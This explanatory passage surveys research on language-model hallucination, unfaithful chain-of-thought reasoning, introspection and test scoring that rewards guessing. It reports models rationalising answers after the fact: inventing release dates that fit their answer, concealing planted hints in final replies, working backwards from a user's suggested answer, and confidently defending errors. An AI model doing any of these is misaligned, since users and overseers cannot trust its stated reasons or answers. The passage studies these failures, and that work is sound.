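Sometimes the model repeated its error when asked about it separately. GPT-4 named Willis Smith as a North Carolina senator who had attended Dartmouth College. Smith never attended Dartmouth, but in a new session GPT-4 said that he had and added that he graduated in 1917. Zhang and colleagues don't count such cases as snowballing, since the model showed no sign of having the right fact.

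### How many sisters does Alice's brother have?

Alice has four sisters and one brother. How many sisters does her brother have? The answer is five, because Alice is his sister too. In *Alice in Wonderland*, Nezhurina, Cipolina-Kun and colleagues (2024) gave dozens of models four versions of this puzzle that differed only in the numbers. They ran each version at least 30 times with each type of prompt. Most models were right less than 20% of the time, and some, including Cohere's Command R+, were never right.

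*Detecting generalization deficits in large language and reasoning models* (Nezhurina, Cipolina-Kun and colleagues, 2026), a later paper from the same group, reports average accuracy for prompts that let the models write out their working. GPT-4o did best, at 59%, followed by Claude 3 Opus at 51% and GPT-4 at 48%. Accuracy varied widely between versions of the question. GPT-4 was nearly always right when Alice had four brothers and one sister, and nearly always wrong when she had four sisters and one brother.

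The usual mistake was to leave Alice out and answer "four". On the harder versions this was the most common reply, so asking many times and taking the majority answer would not help. Yet most of the models did well when asked how many girls there were in total, which has the same answer. They could count Alice as a girl but often failed to count her as her brother's sister.

An early "yes" or "no" can't be the whole explanation here, because the swings remained when the prompt told models to think carefully and double-check before answering. The mistake can occur within the reasoning. If a model starts by writing that Alice's brother has the same sisters as Alice, it can do every later step correctly and still reach the wrong answer, four.

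The models often defended their wrong answers with great confidence. Claude 3 Opus wrote that its "logic holds up" and that it had found no mistakes. Command R+ called a wrong conclusion "straightforward and clear". Llama 2 70B wrote that its conclusion might seem counterintuitive but was correct. Some explanations included irrelevant ideas. Command R+, for example, discussed non-binary gender and cultural differences in who counts as family. When the researchers asked models to look again, they readily agreed but usually failed to find the mistake.

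Newer models did better, but it is hard to tell how much of the improvement is general. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released shortly after the puzzle became public, solved nearly every version of it but did much worse on a similar puzzle about Alice and Bob that the researchers had not yet published. They suspected that the original puzzle was in its training data. To test whether this could explain the pattern, they trained a small Llama model on examples of the original. It also improved greatly on that puzzle but still did badly on the unpublished one.

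The researchers tested reasoning models, which are trained to write a long chain of thought before answering, on a version of the puzzle with friends instead of siblings. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from January 2025, got 59% right. A smaller DeepSeek model, trained on reasoning that a larger one had written, got 0.3%, although it scored 94% on a set of competition mathematics problems. OpenAI's o3-mini, also from January 2025, averaged above 70% across this puzzle and two harder ones, while the largest models without such training stayed below 20%. o3-mini is the newest of the 2026 paper's main test models, so the results describe models from early 2025, and models have improved a great deal since then. The puzzle is also now so well known that a right answer from a current model would be weak evidence of reasoning.

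### Black luggage

Asking a model to check a statement works only if the question doesn't push it towards an answer. The GDELT Project's *When Light Is Dark, Heavy Is Light & Expensive Is Cheap*, a blog post apparently from mid-2023, quotes what a commercial AI search service wrote about carry-on bags, including the claim that black luggage is more likely to get dirty than lighter luggage because dirt shows more on dark surfaces. But dirt being easier to see doesn't mean that a bag collects more of it.

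The post's writer asked ChatGPT whether the sentence contained any logical errors, and told it to answer yes or no and then explain. ChatGPT answered "No" and called the reasoning sound. When the writer instead asked what was wrong with the sentence, ChatGPT correctly explained that the colour affects how visible dirt is, not how much there is.

ChatGPT was asked the same two questions about three other false sentences. When asked neutrally, it found no fault in any of them, and it defended the claim that heavier bags are easier to lift into overhead bins on the grounds that they can be more stable. When told that something was wrong, it explained the error in two of the three, but still defended the claim that checking a bag for a fee is cheaper than carrying it on for free.

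The writer also tried a true sentence, describing a 1.3-pound power bank as weighing "just a hair more" than a 1.2-pound one. ChatGPT accepted it when asked neutrally. When asked "What is wrong with this sentence?", ChatGPT objected that the first power bank was "slightly" heavier, not a hair heavier. The question assumes the sentence contains an error, and ChatGPT accepted that false premise.

In this small test, ChatGPT's verdict depended more on the wording of the question than on the sentence. The neutral question also asked for the verdict before the explanation, the same order that led to errors with primes. A narrower question, such as "Does dirt land more often on black surfaces?", would probably be a better check, because it asks about one fact and doesn't suggest that anyone has made a mistake.

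### Reasoning before answering

The obvious remedy is to have the model give its reasons before its answer. Zhang and colleagues added "Let's think step by step" to the end of each question, and the error rates fell sharply.

| Questions | ChatGPT, original prompt | ChatGPT, step by step | GPT-4, original prompt | GPT-4, step by step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Primes | 68% | 0.4% | 75% | 7% |
| Senators | 31% | 0% | 87% | 0% |
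| Flights | 82% | 28% | 88% | 4% |

Some errors now appeared in the reasoning. In one flight question, ChatGPT listed three flights out of a city that had only two, then chose the invented one as the next step. GPT-4 made 58 errors with the new prompt, and 55 of them (95%) involved a false claim that it rejected when asked separately. That share is high, but the count is far below the 1,086 such cases under the original prompt. The researchers also saw some right answers that followed from invalid steps. Whether written steps ever reflect what produced the answer is a separate question.

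The prompt didn't help every model. Llama 2 made as many errors as before, and its error rate on primes rose from 50% to 73%. It was also less effective when Zhang and colleagues combined three problems into one question, such as whether any of three numbers is not prime. ChatGPT and GPT-4 then got more than half of the questions wrong on average, and the researchers found the models committing themselves too early again, this time partway through the reply. (The sample question in the paper contains a slip of its own: it includes 2171 among the primes, but 2171 is 13 × 167.)

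Longer reasoning also makes an early mistake harder to detect. *The Hallucination Snowball*, a follow-up from 2026, inserted 346 false facts into the first stage of a financial analysis that four AI agents passed from one to the next. The agents carried the false figures into calculations, then prose, then conclusions. GPT-4o detected 72% of the errors at the first stage but only 51% at the last.

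Zhang and colleagues proposed two changes to training: teaching models to reason before they answer, and giving them examples of wrong solutions followed by a retraction. Developers now routinely train models to reason first, and results on the puzzles about Alice's relatives suggest that it helps. On a harder puzzle about her cousins, GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus were right less than 20% of the time, while o1-preview, an OpenAI reasoning model from September 2024, was right nearly every time. A reasoning model can try divisions before answering "yes" or "no", and a model that can run code can write a short program to do them.

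Reasoning helps when the model already has the information it needs and has to combine it. The rules of division and the list of flights are enough to answer the questions about primes and routes, but no one can work out a person's date of birth from their name. The perfect scores on senators are consistent with this, even though GPT-4 had some of the senators' colleges wrong. The right answer was always "no", so a model that failed to recall a matching senator would still be right. Questions that ask for a name or a date have no such default answer. OpenAI's o4-mini reasons before it answers, yet without web access it got most of the SimpleQA questions wrong. Kalai and colleagues compare models to students who guess on a hard exam. When the fact is missing, reasoning can at most help the model recognise that it is about to guess, and whether it then abstains depends on what its training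 rewarded.

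## Reversed comparisons and reasons that did not produce the answer

Having a model reason before it answers removes many errors, but the reasons it writes may not be what produced the answer, even though they come first. One way to test for this is to ask for a comparison in both directions. "Is X larger than Y?" and "Is Y larger than X?" have opposite answers unless X and Y are equal, so a model that answers "yes" to both has contradicted itself. Comparing its two sets of reasons shows what it changed to justify the same answer.

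### Asking in both directions

Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, put 4,834 such pairs of questions to 15 models, counting three settings of Claude 3.7 Sonnet separately, and to one base model. The questions covered 29 sets of facts, including the release dates of films, the lengths of books and the latitudes of US counties. The researchers chose fairly obscure films, people and places to make the questions hard, required at least two sources for every fact, and had GPT-4o discard ambiguous questions. As they improved this filter, the range of results across models fell from 3.2–19.6% to 0.04–13.5%. One of the researchers still judged about 2% of a sample of the remaining pairs ambiguous.

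The prompt told the model to think step by step and then answer yes or no. Each model answered every question ten times, which gives 20 answers per pair. A model that always gets both questions right answers "yes" ten times and "no" ten times. The researchers counted a pair as unfaithful if it met all of these conditions:

- The model's accuracy on the two questions differs by at least 50 percentage points, which means that at least 15 of the 20 answers are the same.
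- Across all questions of that type, such as whether one US county is north of another, the model leans towards "yes" or "no" by at least 5 points from an even split.
- The question with the lower accuracy is one where this lean favours the wrong answer.

When asked whether Carson City, Nevada is north of Cape May County, New Jersey, DeepSeek-R1 answered "no" six times out of ten. When the places were swapped, it answered "no" all ten times. Carson City is slightly further north, so the model was right 40% of the time on the first question and 100% on the second. In its wrong answers, it compared Carson City with the northernmost point of the county. For the swapped question, it used the county's main latitude. Either standard might be defensible, but the model used the one that supported "no".

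Requiring an overall lean helps to exclude guesswork. A model that answered at random, with even odds, would give 15 or more answers in one given direction for about 2% of pairs, but it would show no lean across a whole type of question. The researchers also collected 100 answers per question from the eight models with the lowest rates. On average, about 76% of the flagged pairs still met the conditions.

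| Model | Unfaithful pairs |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 13.49% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 7.42% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 6.54% |
| Qwen 32B | 4.50% |
| Llama 3.1 70B (base model) | 3.25% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2.17% |
| Llama 3.3 70B Instruct | 2.09% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1.84% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 1.23% |
| ChatGPT-4o | 0.49% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet v2 | 0.45% |
| GPT-4o (August 2024) | 0.37% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.37% |
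| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, up to 64,000 tokens of reasoning | 0.25% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.14% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, up to 1,024 tokens of reasoning | 0.04% |

All of these models date from 2025 or earlier. The Llama base model did worse than the later chat version, so training on human approval can't be the only cause. Reasoning models mostly did well, but more reasoning did not always help. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had about 12 unfaithful pairs with the larger reasoning allowance, instead of 2 with the smaller one. With the larger allowance, it sometimes invented reasons for a yes or a no on questions it had declined to answer, for lack of information, with the smaller one. Letting models answer "N/A" helped most of the five models tested, but GPT-4o-mini, the worst case, only went from 13.5% to 12.8%.

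A model can have a rate near zero even if its stated reasons are not the ones that produced its answers. The test detects only reasons that lead to contradictory answers, so it misses reasons that are inaccurate but consistent.

### One film with two release dates

The researchers asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with extended reasoning, about two Indian films: Subhash Ghai's *Taal* and Velu Prabakaran's *Puratchikkaaran*. It answered yes 25 times out of 25 when asked whether *Taal* came out later than *Puratchikkaaran*, and yes 23 times out of 25 when asked the reverse.

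The model always gave the correct year for *Taal*, 1999, but its year for *Puratchikkaaran* changed between replies. In one reply, the model gave 1990 and concluded that *Taal* was later. In a reply to the reversed question, it gave 2013 and concluded that *Taal* was earlier. Each conclusion follows from the dates given, so someone who saw only one of the replies would find nothing wrong with the logic.

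The model apparently had no date to recall. The researchers asked it directly when *Puratchikkaaran* came out. With extended reasoning off, it replied every time that it had no specific information. With extended reasoning on, it gave 1987 twice, 2008, "2008–2009" and 2013. In 32% of its reasoning about the comparisons, it wrote that it was unsure of the date, but its final replies never mentioned this.

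### Whether the answer came first

Arcuschin and colleagues call this pattern implicit post-hoc rationalisation. They think the wording of the question biases the model towards an answer, and the model then writes reasons to fit. They accept that they have not proved this. The wording might instead affect which date the model recalls, and the model might then reason correctly from that date. The stated reasons would then produce the answer, and only the recall would be skewed. Variation in recall that is unrelated to the wording can't explain the film example, because the date would then fall before 1999 about equally often in both sets of replies.

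Pairs like the one about Carson City are harder to explain by skewed recall, because the model changed its standard of comparison. Among the eight models with at least 30 unfaithful pairs, a median of 18% of those pairs had different arguments but cited the same facts. In a median of 52%, only the facts changed, so skewed recall could still explain many cases. Another model sorted the pairs, and the researchers describe its agreement on the finer categories as moderate.

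They also trained simple formulas, called linear probes, to predict how often Llama 3.3 70B would say "yes" to a given type of question. The probes used the model's internal numbers as it processed the prompt, before it had written any reasoning. On types of question left out of the training, the best probe accounted for 67% of the variation, so the model's lean toward "yes" or "no" was at least partly present before the reasoning began. But this was the best result from many layers and positions, and it is only a correlation. The researchers suggest that later work alter the internal numbers to see whether the answers change.

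A model can also give a right answer with reasons that don't support it. The same paper gave models 215 problems from the Putnam, a difficult mathematics competition for undergraduates. One problem asks for which positive whole numbers n the equation 2aⁿ + 3bⁿ = 4cⁿ has a solution in positive whole numbers. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, without extended reasoning, correctly answered that only n = 1 works. To rule out every other n, it tried one example with n = 2, saw that it failed, and wrote that it had made a "careful examination of the constraints". This proof was not what led the model to n = 1. In a separate conversation, the same model judged the n = 2 step to be obviously invalid, much as GPT-4 rejected its own false factors.

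### Planted hints

Researchers have to infer what influenced a model's answer to a reversed question, but if they plant the influence themselves, they know what an honest explanation should include. Turpin and colleagues introduced this method in 2023, before reasoning models were common. They added misleading features to prompts, such as worked examples in which the positions of the right answers followed a pattern, or an answer attributed to an authority. These features changed the models' answers but did not appear in their chains of thought.

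In 2025, Chen and colleagues at Anthropic applied the method to reasoning models. They added six kinds of hint to multiple-choice questions from two standard tests, MMLU, which covers 57 academic subjects, and GPQA, which contains graduate-level science. When a hint had influenced the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in 25% of cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. The chains of thought that left out the hint were longer than the ones that mentioned it, so brevity didn't explain the omissions. After training that led a model to exploit hints more, it still mentioned them less than 2% of the time.

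In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) ran a similar test on 12 models whose weights are public. Each model answered 498 questions without a hint, then again with each kind of hint. The hints always pointed to a randomly chosen wrong answer. Young counted a hint as influencing a model when the model switched to the hinted answer, which happened 10,276 times. Claude Sonnet 4 judged that the chain of thought acknowledged the hint in 70% of these cases. The rates ranged from 40% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 90% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and bigger models did not reliably acknowledge hints more often.

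For DeepSeek-R1, Young's rate was 75%, almost twice the rate in the Anthropic study. Young's hints were more explicit, which probably made them easier to mention, and the judges may have used different standards. The choice of standard has a large effect. In one method, Claude Sonnet 4 decided whether the reasoning depended on the hint. Another searched for phrases such as "the professor said" and passed only the remaining cases to a panel of three models.

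| Hint | Acknowledged, according to Claude Sonnet 4 | Acknowledged, according to phrase search and panel |
|---|---|---|
| The model chose this answer in an earlier conversation | 36% | 69% |
| A Stanford professor believes this is the answer | 54% | 97% |
| Data attached to the question gives this answer | 70% | 60% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 78% | 81% |
| Someone obtained this answer without authorisation | 79% | 88% |

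Nearly all the chains of thought mentioned the professor, but in many of them Claude Sonnet 4 did not find that the answer relied on the professor's opinion. A model can mention an influence and still present its answer as the result of independent reasoning.

Most users read the final reply rather than the chain of thought, and the final reply mentions the hint much less often. A keyword search found the hint in about 88% of the chains of thought but only 29% of the final replies. For OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and 0%. A companion paper, *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (Young, 2026), sorted 10,506 cases in which a model followed a hint to a wrong answer. The hint appeared in the reasoning but not the reply in 55% of these cases, and in neither in 12%.

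In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) object that leaving something out is not the same as giving false reasons. Any short account of billions of calculations has to omit most of them. They tested three small models and, in line with earlier work, found that at least 80% of hint-driven answers did not mention the hint. They then generated many replies to the same question. For Google's Gemma 3 4B, the chance that at least one of 16 replies mentioned the professor hint rose to nearly 90%. They take this to mean that the model can report the hint's influence but often doesn't. However, the chance stayed below 50% for the other two models, and extra replies made little difference when the hint was hidden in the question's data or in a visual marker.

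The distinction is fair, but the 90% is less reassuring than it looks, because a user normally reads only one reply. If each reply had only a 13% chance of mentioning the professor, there would still be about a 90% chance that at least one of 16 replies did. In the film example, the chain of thought also gave at least one false release date, so the problem was more than an omission.

### How the model added 36 and 59

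The addition of 36 and 59 is a clearer case because Anthropic's researchers could compare the model's explanation with a trace of its computation. They found that Claude 3.5 Haiku combined a rough estimate of the sum with a last digit, but it described the schoolbook method of adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens. The explanation was partly right, because the model did combine the 6 and the 9 to get the last digit. But the trace shows no carried 1 and no separate addition of the tens. The tracing method captures only part of what the model computes, so it can't rule out a carry.

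The researchers have good evidence that the last-digit pathway affects the model's answers. The same features were active when the model predicted the year in a reference to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. Volume 1 came out in 1960, so the year is 1959 + 36, or 1995. When the researchers replaced the features for "6 plus 9" with those for "9 plus 9", the model's prediction changed from 1995 to 1998.

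Claude isn't the only model that adds in a way schoolbooks don't teach. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark found that three other mid-sized models represent numbers as points on a helix, a shape like a coiled spring. They propose that the models add by a method resembling the turning of a clock hand.

In another trace, the researchers found the model working backwards from an answer it had been given. A user asked Claude to find the cosine of 23,423 and multiply it by 5, and said they had worked it out by hand and got 4. Claude can't calculate that cosine directly, so it divided 4 by 5 and gave the cosine as 0.8. (In radians it is about 0.76.) When the researchers changed the user's suggested answer, the model's steps changed to lead to the new one. The model could solve an easier problem, the square root of 0.64. Its steps there were faithful, and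 it calculated the right value whatever the user suggested.

### Sarkar's argument that explanations are further text

Sarkar (2024), in *Large Language Models Cannot Explain Themselves*, argues that we should expect the mismatch. A model writes an explanation of its answer the same way it wrote the answer, by predicting one token after another. A real explanation of the mechanism would draw on the weights, the training data or the internal activity that led to the answer. If the model can't consult any of these while writing the explanation, the explanation can't be based on them. Asking for the answer and the explanation in one prompt may change the answer, but it still doesn't connect the explanation to the mechanism. Sarkar finds "post-hoc rationalisation" too generous a term, since it suggests that the model reflected on what it had done, and proposes "exoplanation" for an explanation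 that comes from outside the process it describes.

Sarkar illustrates the harm with a 2023 incident in which New York lawyers filed a brief citing fake court cases generated by ChatGPT. One of the lawyers had tried to check a case by asking ChatGPT whether it was real. The reply was that the case was real and was in legal databases such as Westlaw and LexisNexis. A search of either database would have shown whether it was. The lawyer was asking whether the case existed, not how the model had reached its answer, but made a similar mistake by treating a second piece of generated text as a check on the first.

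Sarkar would allow such explanations because they can help a user weigh arguments, as long as the system first makes clear that it can't explain its own behaviour.

The argument depends on the "if". When a model writes an explanation, its attention layers can use numbers it computed while producing the answer, as well as the words of the answer. The model therefore has access to some information about how it produced the answer, but experiments are needed to find out whether models use that information.

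### What models can report about themselves

Researchers have run many such experiments since 2025, and the overview *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) calls the results mixed. A model has privileged access to its own states if it can report something that an outside observer with the same record of its behaviour could not work out. In one experiment, researchers trained a model to predict what it would do in hypothetical situations, and the results suggested some such access. *Me, Myself, and π* (2026) also reports privileged access in leading models, though a model that did well on one task did not necessarily do well on another. Tests of grammatical judgement found no sign of privileged access, since models' verdicts on whether sentences were grammatical matched their own internal probabilities no better than they matched those of other models.

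Other researchers have directly changed a model's internal numbers by adding the pattern that represents some concept, then asked whether the model detects anything unusual. *A Sense of Proprioception in Language Models* (2026) lists several studies in which large models did. *Consciousness with the Serial Numbers Filed Off* (2026) concludes from work of this kind that models' self-reports are more than confabulation. Its evidence includes a study in which models described internal processes behind their decisions and became better at it with training.

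Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, re-examined two of the main methods for testing introspection and were not persuaded that they demonstrate it. In one, a model has to predict labels that researchers derived from its internal states. Simple classifiers given only the input text did just as well, so success doesn't require access to those states. In the other, a model has to detect tampering with its internal states. The models could not reliably distinguish tampering from odd changes to the input, so they may have detected only that something was wrong.

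Even an accurate report may not come from introspection. A model trained on Anthropic's account of 36 + 59 could correctly describe the two pathways by repeating what it had read. To count as introspection, the report would have to depend on the state it describes and change when that state changes. The evidence supports limited access to internal states in some tasks, but it gives a user no good reason to trust a particular model's account of why it gave a particular answer.

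### People also misreport their reasons

In a 1977 review of experiments, the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson showed that people often explain their choices by reasons that were not the causes. In one experiment, shoppers compared four identical pairs of stockings. They tended to choose the pair furthest to the right, but said they had chosen it for its quality. Almost all of them denied that its position had mattered. In later experiments on what psychologists call choice blindness, participants chose the more attractive of two faces in photographs, and the experimenter secretly handed them the other photograph. Many didn't notice, and gave reasons for preferring the face they had turned down.

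The stocking experiment closely resembles the reversed questions. In both, the order of the options influences the answer, but the explanation leaves out the order and offers a reason of the kind people usually give. Nisbett and Wilson thought that people in this position rely on general beliefs about why anyone would make such a choice. A model trained on human writing has many such beliefs to imitate, which fits with its explaining addition the way schools teach it.

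The analogy is weaker in other respects. The shoppers gave their reasons after choosing, whereas a chain of thought comes before the answer and can change it. The shoppers also presumably believed their reasons. The experiments on models compare written reasons with influences on the answer or with internal activity, so they don't depend on whether the model believes its reasons.

### Guessing the age of a writer

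*Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (Lee, October 2026) examined the explanations that newer models gave after learning that they were wrong. It used handwritten answers to the exam question "What is happiness? Are you happy?" from three students, a male aged 17, a female aged 28 and a male aged 45. The 17-year-old's answer was the most formal and cautious, and the 45-year-old's was about season tickets for ice hockey. Six models had to match the answers to the writers and state their confidence. Random matching would get a third right.

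After most sessions, Lee revealed who had written each text and asked the model to explain its choices. The last column shows how many explanations contained "stereotype" or a related word. The other figures come from sessions where the models received no background about the texts.

| Model | Accuracy | Average confidence | Explanations mentioning stereotypes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 94% | 67% | 18 of 96 |
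| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76% | 87% | 10 of 52 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 63% | 64% | 16 of 114 |
| Grok 4.5 | 35% | 73% | 5 of 113 |
| GPT-4o (2024) | 25% | 86% | 2 of 114 |
| DeepSeek V4 | 23% | 88% | 68 of 114 |

DeepSeek V4 had the lowest accuracy and the highest confidence, and it wrote the most self-critical explanations. For example, it wrote that it had stereotyped enthusiasm for sport as adolescent. It also began 108 of the 114 explanations with thanks to the user. Its number of errors can't explain the self-criticism, because GPT-4o made about as many and hardly ever mentioned stereotypes.

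Lee concludes that such explanations are better read as a genre of plausible text than as a record of what produced the judgement. DeepSeek V4's diagnosis might well be correct, but a model that has learned that the teenager wrote the formal answer can suggest stereotyping without any access to its own processing, as could anyone who had read the three texts. The study was limited to three texts on one topic, chosen to run against stereotypes, and it counted words rather than judging whether each diagnosis was right. Every session also started afresh, so a model could not learn from its earlier explanations.

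### Why rebutting the reason may not correct the answer

Suppose a model writes that a cow's egg is larger than a chicken's because cows are larger animals. A user might object that egg size follows body size only loosely, and mention the kiwi, which lays a large egg for its size. If the model got its answer from the rule about size, the objection may correct it. But if the form of the question produced the answer and the model added the rule afterwards, refuting the rule doesn't remove the question's influence. The model can then keep the answer and give another reason, as Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave whichever release date supported its answer.

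A model's written reasons do sometimes affect its answer. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) found that inserting sentences into models' chains of thought reliably changed their answers. When asked afterwards what had influenced them, most models rarely mentioned the inserted text. Zaman and Srivastava took answers where the model had followed a hint without mentioning it, and replaced the whole chain of thought with three dots. More than 20% of these answers changed in many of their tests, and 60% changed in one. The rest stayed the same without the model's written reasons.

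To counter the assumption that formal writing comes from an older person, Lee added a sentence to the prompt in some sessions saying that writers may adapt their style to their audience, as a student does when writing for a teacher. GPT-5.6 Sol's accuracy rose from 63% to 84% with this addition. The accuracy of DeepSeek V4, the model that most often blamed stereotypes afterwards, went from 23% to 18%, a change small enough to be chance.

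As with a doubtful premise, it is safer to ask about the underlying fact by itself in a new conversation. For the two films, that fact was the release date of *Puratchikkaaran*. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with extended reasoning off, wrote that it didn't know the date.

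## A researcher's birthday and the reward for guessing

In May 2025, Adam Tauman Kalai, a researcher at OpenAI, and his colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, a large Chinese model, for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. On three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all wrong because his birthday is in autumn. The question had a true premise, and the model could not have worked out the date by reasoning.

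The researchers also asked three chatbots for the title of Kalai's dissertation, which he completed at Carnegie Mellon University in 2001. ChatGPT got the university right but the title and year wrong. DeepSeek's chatbot placed the work at Harvard in 2005, and Meta's Llama placed it at MIT in 2007, each with a different invented title.

They argue that pretraining leads a model to produce some false statements of this kind, and that the tests developers use to compare finished models then reward guessing. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) revises the argument for the journal Nature and adds experiments.

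### Facts that appear only once

Suppose a training text contains 1,000 sentences that give somebody's birthday, and 200 of them are about people whose birthdays appear nowhere else in the text. If we removed one of the 1,000 sentences at random, there would be a 20% chance that the other 999 didn't include that person's birthday. Similarly, a new sentence from the same source would have about a 20% chance of giving a birthday that wasn't already in the text. This way of estimating what a sample has missed goes back to the mathematician Alan Turing.

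A base model learns to match its training text, so when it gets questions from the same source, it answers about as often as the text does. About 20% of the birthdays it gives will then be for people whose birthdays were not in its training text. It can only guess among 365 dates for these people, so nearly all of these answers will be wrong, and its error rate on birthdays will be at least about 20%.

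The number of facts the model saw once gives an estimate of how many it never saw. A model could in principle memorise all 200 dates it saw once and still make these errors. If it also forgets some of those dates, its error rate will be above the floor.

The exact result holds with at least 99% probability:

error rate ≥ s − 2/w − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here s is the share of training examples whose fact appears only once, w is the number of possible wrong answers, N is the number of training examples, and δ measures how badly calibrated the model is. For birthdays, w is 364. With s = 0.2, a perfectly calibrated model and 100 million examples, the lower bound on the error rate is 0.2 − 0.005 − 0.015, or about 18%. With a million examples, the third term grows to 0.118 and the bound falls to about 8%. Kalai and colleagues also prove that a calibrated model can have an error rate of roughly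 s, so no one could prove a much higher lower bound for this setting.

In *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), Kalai and Santosh Vempala proved a similar lower limit on hallucination for models that generate statements without a prompt. The newer result covers models that answer questions, and it allows the training text to contain any number of "I don't know" replies. According to Kalai and colleagues, later experiments by Miao and Kearns largely confirmed the relationship between facts that appear once in the training text, calibration and hallucination.

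The formula sets almost no minimum error rate for facts that are repeated often. Nearly every country's capital appears many times in training text, so s is close to zero, and models rarely get capitals wrong.

### Judging statements and producing them

The birthday result is a special case of a more general one, which compares producing true statements with recognising them. Imagine a test in which half the statements are true ones from the training source and the other half are errors picked at random. Any language model can take this test, because it gives every statement a probability. If there are w possible errors, we count the model as accepting a statement when its probability is above 1/w, and as rejecting it otherwise. Let m be the share of statements it misjudges, and v the number of valid statements. Then

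error rate when generating ≥ 2m − v/w − δ.

A model that has never seen a particular person's birthday gives each date a probability of 1/365. This is below the cutoff of 1/364, so the model rejects every date. Its only mistake is rejecting the true date, which makes up half the test, so m is 0.5. The formula then gives a minimum error rate of 1 − 1/364, or 99.7%. If the model writes a date, it will be wrong 364 times out of 365, which is also 99.7%.

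The last term, δ, is the difference between the model's own text and the training text in the share of statements that the model rates above the threshold. If δ is not zero, scaling the probabilities of those statements up or down would reduce the penalty that pretraining tries to minimise. Pretraining therefore tends to remove this difference, which pushes the model towards making these errors.

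A model can get below the floor by departing from the frequencies in its training text. Kalai and colleagues give the example of a program that answers from a database and a calculator and replies "I don't know" to everything else, so it never hallucinates. They conclude that hallucination is inevitable only for base models. Post-training could, in principle, teach a model to decline whenever it lacks a fact.

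The floor also doesn't account for every error. Authors and publishers mention a book or article in many places, so few titles should appear only once, yet invented references are among the best-known hallucinations. Kalai and colleagues attribute these errors to the model itself, since a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database would. They illustrate this kind of failure with an old type of program that predicted each word from only the previous two. After "completely out of", the program can't use the "she" or "he" that began the sentence, so it has to get "her mind" or "his mind" wrong half the time, however much text it was trained on.

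### A test that gives nothing for "I don't know"

Most tests of language models give one point for a right answer and nothing for anything else. If a model has a chance c of being right, a guess scores c points on average and "I don't know" scores zero. Guessing therefore gives a higher average score, however small c is.

On 3,650 questions about unknown birthdays, a model that always guesses would get about 10 right and 3,640 wrong. A model that always declines to answer would get none right and none wrong, and would rank lower on a leaderboard.

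Kalai and colleagues reviewed ten influential tests, including science and mathematics exams and a set of programming tasks. Nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, uses another model to grade replies on a ten-point scale. Under its instructions, a reply that doesn't help the user should get 3 or 4, and a fair reply that may contain hallucinations should get 5 or 6, so an invented answer could score higher than an honest "I don't know". Several of the other tests also use models as graders, and these graders sometimes accept long answers that are wrong.

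Developers don't usually train models directly on the tests, and Kalai and colleagues acknowledge in OpenAI's summary that evaluations don't directly cause hallucinations. They claim that developers choose data, training methods and model versions partly by test scores. A change that makes a model decline to answer more often tends to lower its accuracy score, so the developer may drop the change.

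### Making a bad guess cost something

The remedy they propose is to subtract points for wrong answers. If a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses L points and "I don't know" earns 0, the expected score of a guess is

c − (1 − c)L.

If the model should decline to answer when its confidence is below a threshold t, we can set L = t/(1 − t). Multiplying the expected score by (1 − t) then gives c(1 − t) − (1 − c)t, which simplifies to c − t. A guess therefore gains points on average when c is greater than t and loses them when c is smaller.

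For a threshold of 75%, the penalty is 0.75/0.25, or 3 points.

| Chance of being right | Expected score of a guess |
|---|---|
| 90% | 0.9 − 0.1 × 3 = 0.6 |
| 75% | 0.75 − 0.25 × 3 = 0 |
| 60% | 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 |
| 1 in 365 | about −2.99 |

The 2025 paper mistakenly gives the penalty for this threshold as 2, but the version in Nature has 3. A threshold of 50% needs a penalty of 1 point, and one of 90% needs a penalty of 9. An examiner can get the same effect by giving t points for "I don't know" and nothing for a wrong answer.

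Some human exams already work this way. Kalai and colleagues mention India's entrance exams for engineering and medicine, and earlier versions of the American SAT. Researchers on hallucination have also used penalties, but usually without telling the model. The new proposal from Kalai and colleagues is to state the scoring rule in each question, which they call an open rubric, and to do this in the well-known tests rather than in separate tests of hallucination. Otherwise, they argue, a separate test will have little influence compared with the many that reward guessing.

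### Two models with almost the same accuracy

OpenAI's results for two of its small reasoning models show how much accuracy alone can leave out. Both models answered the SimpleQA questions without web access. The last three rows give their scores per 100 questions under the penalties above.

| | GPT-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 22% | 24% |
| Wrong | 26% | 75% |
| Declined | 52% | 1% |
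| Score with no penalty | 22 | 24 |
| Score with a penalty of 1 | −4 | −51 |
| Score with a penalty of 3 | −56 | −201 |

On accuracy alone, o4-mini scores two points higher, although it gave nearly three times as many wrong answers. A penalty of about 0.04 points per error would reverse the order. With a penalty of 1 or more, a program that declined every question would score higher than both.

For the Nature paper, Kalai and colleagues repeated the comparison, calling the newer model GPT-5-mini. With the ordinary questions, it got 16.0% right and declined 63.2%, while o4-mini got 20.6% right and declined 2.6%. They then added an instruction to make a best guess because only right answers would earn credit. GPT-5-mini almost stopped declining and got 21.8% right, compared with 20.2% for o4-mini.

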